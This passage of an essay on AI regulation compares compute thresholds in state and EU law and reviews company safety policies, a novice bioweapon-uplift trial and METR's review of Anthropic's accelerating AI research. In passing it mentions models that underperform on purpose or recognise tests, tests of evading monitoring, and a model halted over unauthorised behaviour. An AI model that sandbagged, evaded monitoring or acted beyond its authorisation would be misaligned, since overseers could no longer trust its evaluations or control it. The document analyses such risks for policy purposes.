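operations after *t* years. With *g* = 3, that is about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. To keep catching the same capability, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year. Even if California adopted every recommendation promptly, its threshold would lag by about a year, and would therefore be roughly three times too high.

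The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as at 27 July 2026, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU threshold but below the threshold in both state laws. At the rate just assumed, training compute would take a little over two years to grow from the EU threshold to the state one.

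The EU can also correct errors for a single model. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Providers of models above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that their model does not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Article 52, reproduced by Hannes Snellman, allows the Commission to update the criteria for designation by delegated act. A provider can later ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but must give new reasons. Catching a missed model depends on someone noticing that a model below the threshold is dangerous, and a provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP has little reason to volunteer that information.

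Article 51 also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. The European Commission has described systemic risks as those of the most advanced models "at any given point in time". That definition implies that the threshold should rise as newer models overtake older ones. But if the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training gets cheaper, because the ability stays dangerous when more companies can afford it. Lowering the threshold serves precaution better, and raising it is defensible only for harms that society has learned to handle in the meantime.

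Pretraining loss might be a better basis for limits than computation. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on it. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that this was better than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. thezvi quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and objects that the measure leaves out later training and is hard to compare between companies.

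Kaplan's figures bear out the first objection. They compare loss with an index of general capability, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports several of them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss is better, so a limit at 0.89 would have raised a false alarm about GPT-4.5 and missed the danger from o3, the more capable model. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and audits by outsiders who work inside the company.

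The simplest way to fix a law is probably to keep the compute threshold and add a second criterion. A model would count as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if it matched a model above that threshold on agreed tests. Developers would still know before training whether the first criterion applied, and would run the tests before release. Regulators would also need access to the training records, because a developer might let its model underperform and models can sometimes recognise a test. Since the laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, the states could start with a broad definition and narrow it later.

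Computing power matters even more for international agreements. Several proposals rely on monitoring the large data centres that advanced training is supposed to need, and backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for these proposals. If a dangerous model needs less hardware each year, inspectors have to watch more and smaller sites. Verification can still be useful, but any agreed limit will work for less time.

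### Britain's order of business

Britain has no general AI statute to update. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a domestic bill, although a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September.

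There are reasons to seek international agreement before legislating: a country avoids writing a training threshold such as 10^26 operations into law and later having to remove it, and the danger of losing control of an AI system crosses borders. But principles can stay the same as evidence changes only because someone else sets the details, and no British regulator yet has that job for the most advanced models. Much of a bill could go ahead without waiting for the G20. For example, a duty to report incidents would give British negotiators better evidence for the talks, and Parliament could adjust the duty once other countries had agreed on a common form.

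## AI companies' safeguards adopted before proof of danger

Before any of these laws took effect, several AI developers published safety policies committing them to add safeguards when their models reached stated levels of dangerous capability. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards without proof that their models had reached the relevant level. In November 2026 Anthropic went further and declared that it had met a threshold because of progress it expected but had not yet observed.

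### How a company safety policy works

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The policy starts from a capability threshold, something a model could do that would make it dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company evaluates new models against the threshold and promises not to release a model that reaches it until stronger safeguards are in place. Some of these safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, and others protect its weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without those limits.

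Evaluations often leave it unclear whether a model has reached the threshold for stricter safeguards. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to apply those safeguards unless it had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The burden of proof therefore fell on Anthropic, much as it falls on the manufacturer in pesticide law. But Anthropic also decided whether it had met that burden, whereas a regulator decides this for pesticides.

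### The biological safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed this protection. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, but had warned that its next models might. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the older standard.

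The new safeguards concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Programs called classifiers scanned users' requests and the model's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. It offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed and might be noticed.

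OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code for its user. It classed the agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and had chosen "a precautionary approach". According to Fortune (2025), the agent was to refuse requests that might help someone make a bioweapon, and other systems would flag suspicious requests for expert review.

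Both decisions look reasonable on what the companies knew. The possible harm was severe and irreversible, and the safeguards were cheap. Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions from legitimate users. Take the benefits of 20 and the damage of 150 from the earlier worked example. If safeguards sacrifice 1 per cent of the benefits and prevent half the damage, they are worthwhile whenever

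0.5 × 150 × *p* > 0.2,

which means a probability of harm, *p*, above about 0.3 per cent. Keeping the technology off the market until a perfect test was ready required a probability of about 7 per cent. A company can also switch off a classifier far more easily than the EU can lift its ban on hormone-treated beef.

The companies were less precise about what would happen next. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It gave no date and does not seem to have published a later finding on that model. OpenAI set up continuous monitoring. *Risky Business*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praised both the monitoring and the precautionary classification. Monitoring can reveal attempted misuse, but it cannot show whether the agent would have made a novice more capable.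 When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it extended the classification and safeguards to the model's reasoning version with that question still open, and repeated almost word for word that it lacked definitive evidence.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on that question came from outside the companies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

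Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Using a harmless stand-in, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

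The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, though the second comes close (P = 0.059). The third is significant, but one such result among many comparisons is weak evidence. Other signs also favoured AI. The AI group finished growing cells about six days earlier, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The group was weak at assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single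 AI model.

The trial included the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had been worried about. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from 7 August, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore comes close to testing what would have happened if the companies had not taken precautions, and it found no dramatic effect.

The trial also had little chance of finding a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but only four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, too few for a useful comparison. At the internet group's success rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters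 or multiplied it by more than two and a half. At the upper end, about 17 per cent of similar novices using AI would complete the core tasks.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the fairest summary of the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit.

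The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and developers release new models more often than that. They warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, because models, the tools built on them and people's skill in using them all improve. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker would presumably try harder. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack, since nobody had to obtain materials or equip a laboratory.

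The safeguards on Opus 4 may have been unnecessary, at least against novices. But the trial would not have been enough to lift them, because a study that cannot rule out a more than twofold increase does not show that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. A larger trial could narrow the range, but it would have to be repeated as models improved. Hong and colleagues reach a similar view and argue that biosecurity policy should keep adapting to tests of what people can do in real laboratories.

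### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's policy sets another threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. At that pace, dangerous abilities might arrive faster than anyone could build safeguards against them. A trial like the one in Cambridge cannot measure this speedup, because only Anthropic has the data.

The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

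METR then examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff, and published the results on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason to trust the scores more than the self-reports, though some of the gap may come from work that AI cannot speed up.

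METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic admitted that it had not always recognised such accelerations immediately and might miss one in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

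On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had judged its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, not to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

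The observed figures could support either answer. If AI caused two-thirds of the acceleration METR measured, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.6 times the old rate, which is short of a doubling. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the same report and thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold. Measuring a rate of progress also takes months, so a company that waits for a confirmed doubling will learn about it late. Anthropic was right to count expected progress, and doing so was more precautionary than its decision on Opus 4, which concerned a model that already existed.

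Outsiders cannot check the forecast, however, and can check METR's findings only in part. Under their agreement, METR could publish its conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's text, includes METR's warning that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence could also plausibly be read in several ways, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

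McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing the details could increase the danger METR was investigating. It justifies withholding them from the public, but not from a regulator bound by confidentiality.

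### The delay announced on 30 November

Several news organisations reported at the end of November that Anthropic had delayed a model on safety grounds. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January, so the delay affects a model that does not exist yet. Amodei, the chief executive, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The delay could run past January if the company makes too little progress, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

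Anthropic announced other restrictions at the same time. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on more capable successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It had released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 three weeks before.

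Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts. Tech Trenches also found that the company had told investors on 26 October about a delay of more than a month to guard against theft of its weights. Because the delay came before the declaration of 10 November, it should not be presented as triggered by the threshold.

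The investor filing is also the best reason to believe the delay is real, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The strongest outside check on this safety measure came from a law written to protect shareholders, which suggests that AI oversight is weak.

OpenAI had acted on more direct evidence in September. It halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

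### What the law would add

A pesticide company that ignores EFSA's requests for data can lose its approval. METR has no comparable power, and it saw Anthropic's files because Anthropic invited it to. California's law imposes reporting duties, but these fall well short of a right to inspect the evidence. Amodei wants Congress to go further, with proposals that include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, employee-like access for evaluators, and regulators who can block a model's training or release. It is hard to argue that voluntary access is adequate when the head of a leading developer thinks it is not.

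A legal duty of review like the one in food law would also have helped with Opus 4, because Anthropic set no deadline for evaluating the model further. Newer models had replaced Opus 4 by the time anyone might have asked for the result. A useful rule would require the company to publish a finding by a set date or explain why it could not reach one, and to say whether the same doubt applies to the successor model.

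The most important difference is that a company can weaken its own policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy contains capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete notes that the policy lacks the detailed tests for warning signs that were part of the original promise.

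A February 2026 revision went further. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules. The revision also added a public plan for reducing risks and outside review of the company's risk reports.

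Anthropic's reasoning on competitors is partly sound, because one company's restraint prevents less harm if a dangerous capability is already on the market. But the company itself decides which models are comparable, and two companies could each cite the other's latest release as a reason to continue. Competition prompted the relaxation even though the danger had not decreased, and the precautionary principle does not support relaxing safeguards for that reason.

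*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes the companies' best general argument for flexibility. Research on AI risks could take decades to mature, and detailed rules written before then might be ill-conceived. Karnofsky therefore recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early, notice what goes wrong and revise them, as they do with their products. Critics should ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, instead of complaining that the first version lacks rigour. Companies would also probably promise less if they could never retract a promise.

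This is a good case for letting companies change their tests and safeguards quickly, but a weaker one for letting them lower the level of protection without notice. A law could allow technical changes at any time but require a company that wants to relax a commitment to publish its evidence first and wait while an outside body examines it. Competitors would have to be under the same rule, because otherwise a company that kept its promises could lose ground to one that had made none. Anthropic cited this problem when it relaxed its policy in February.
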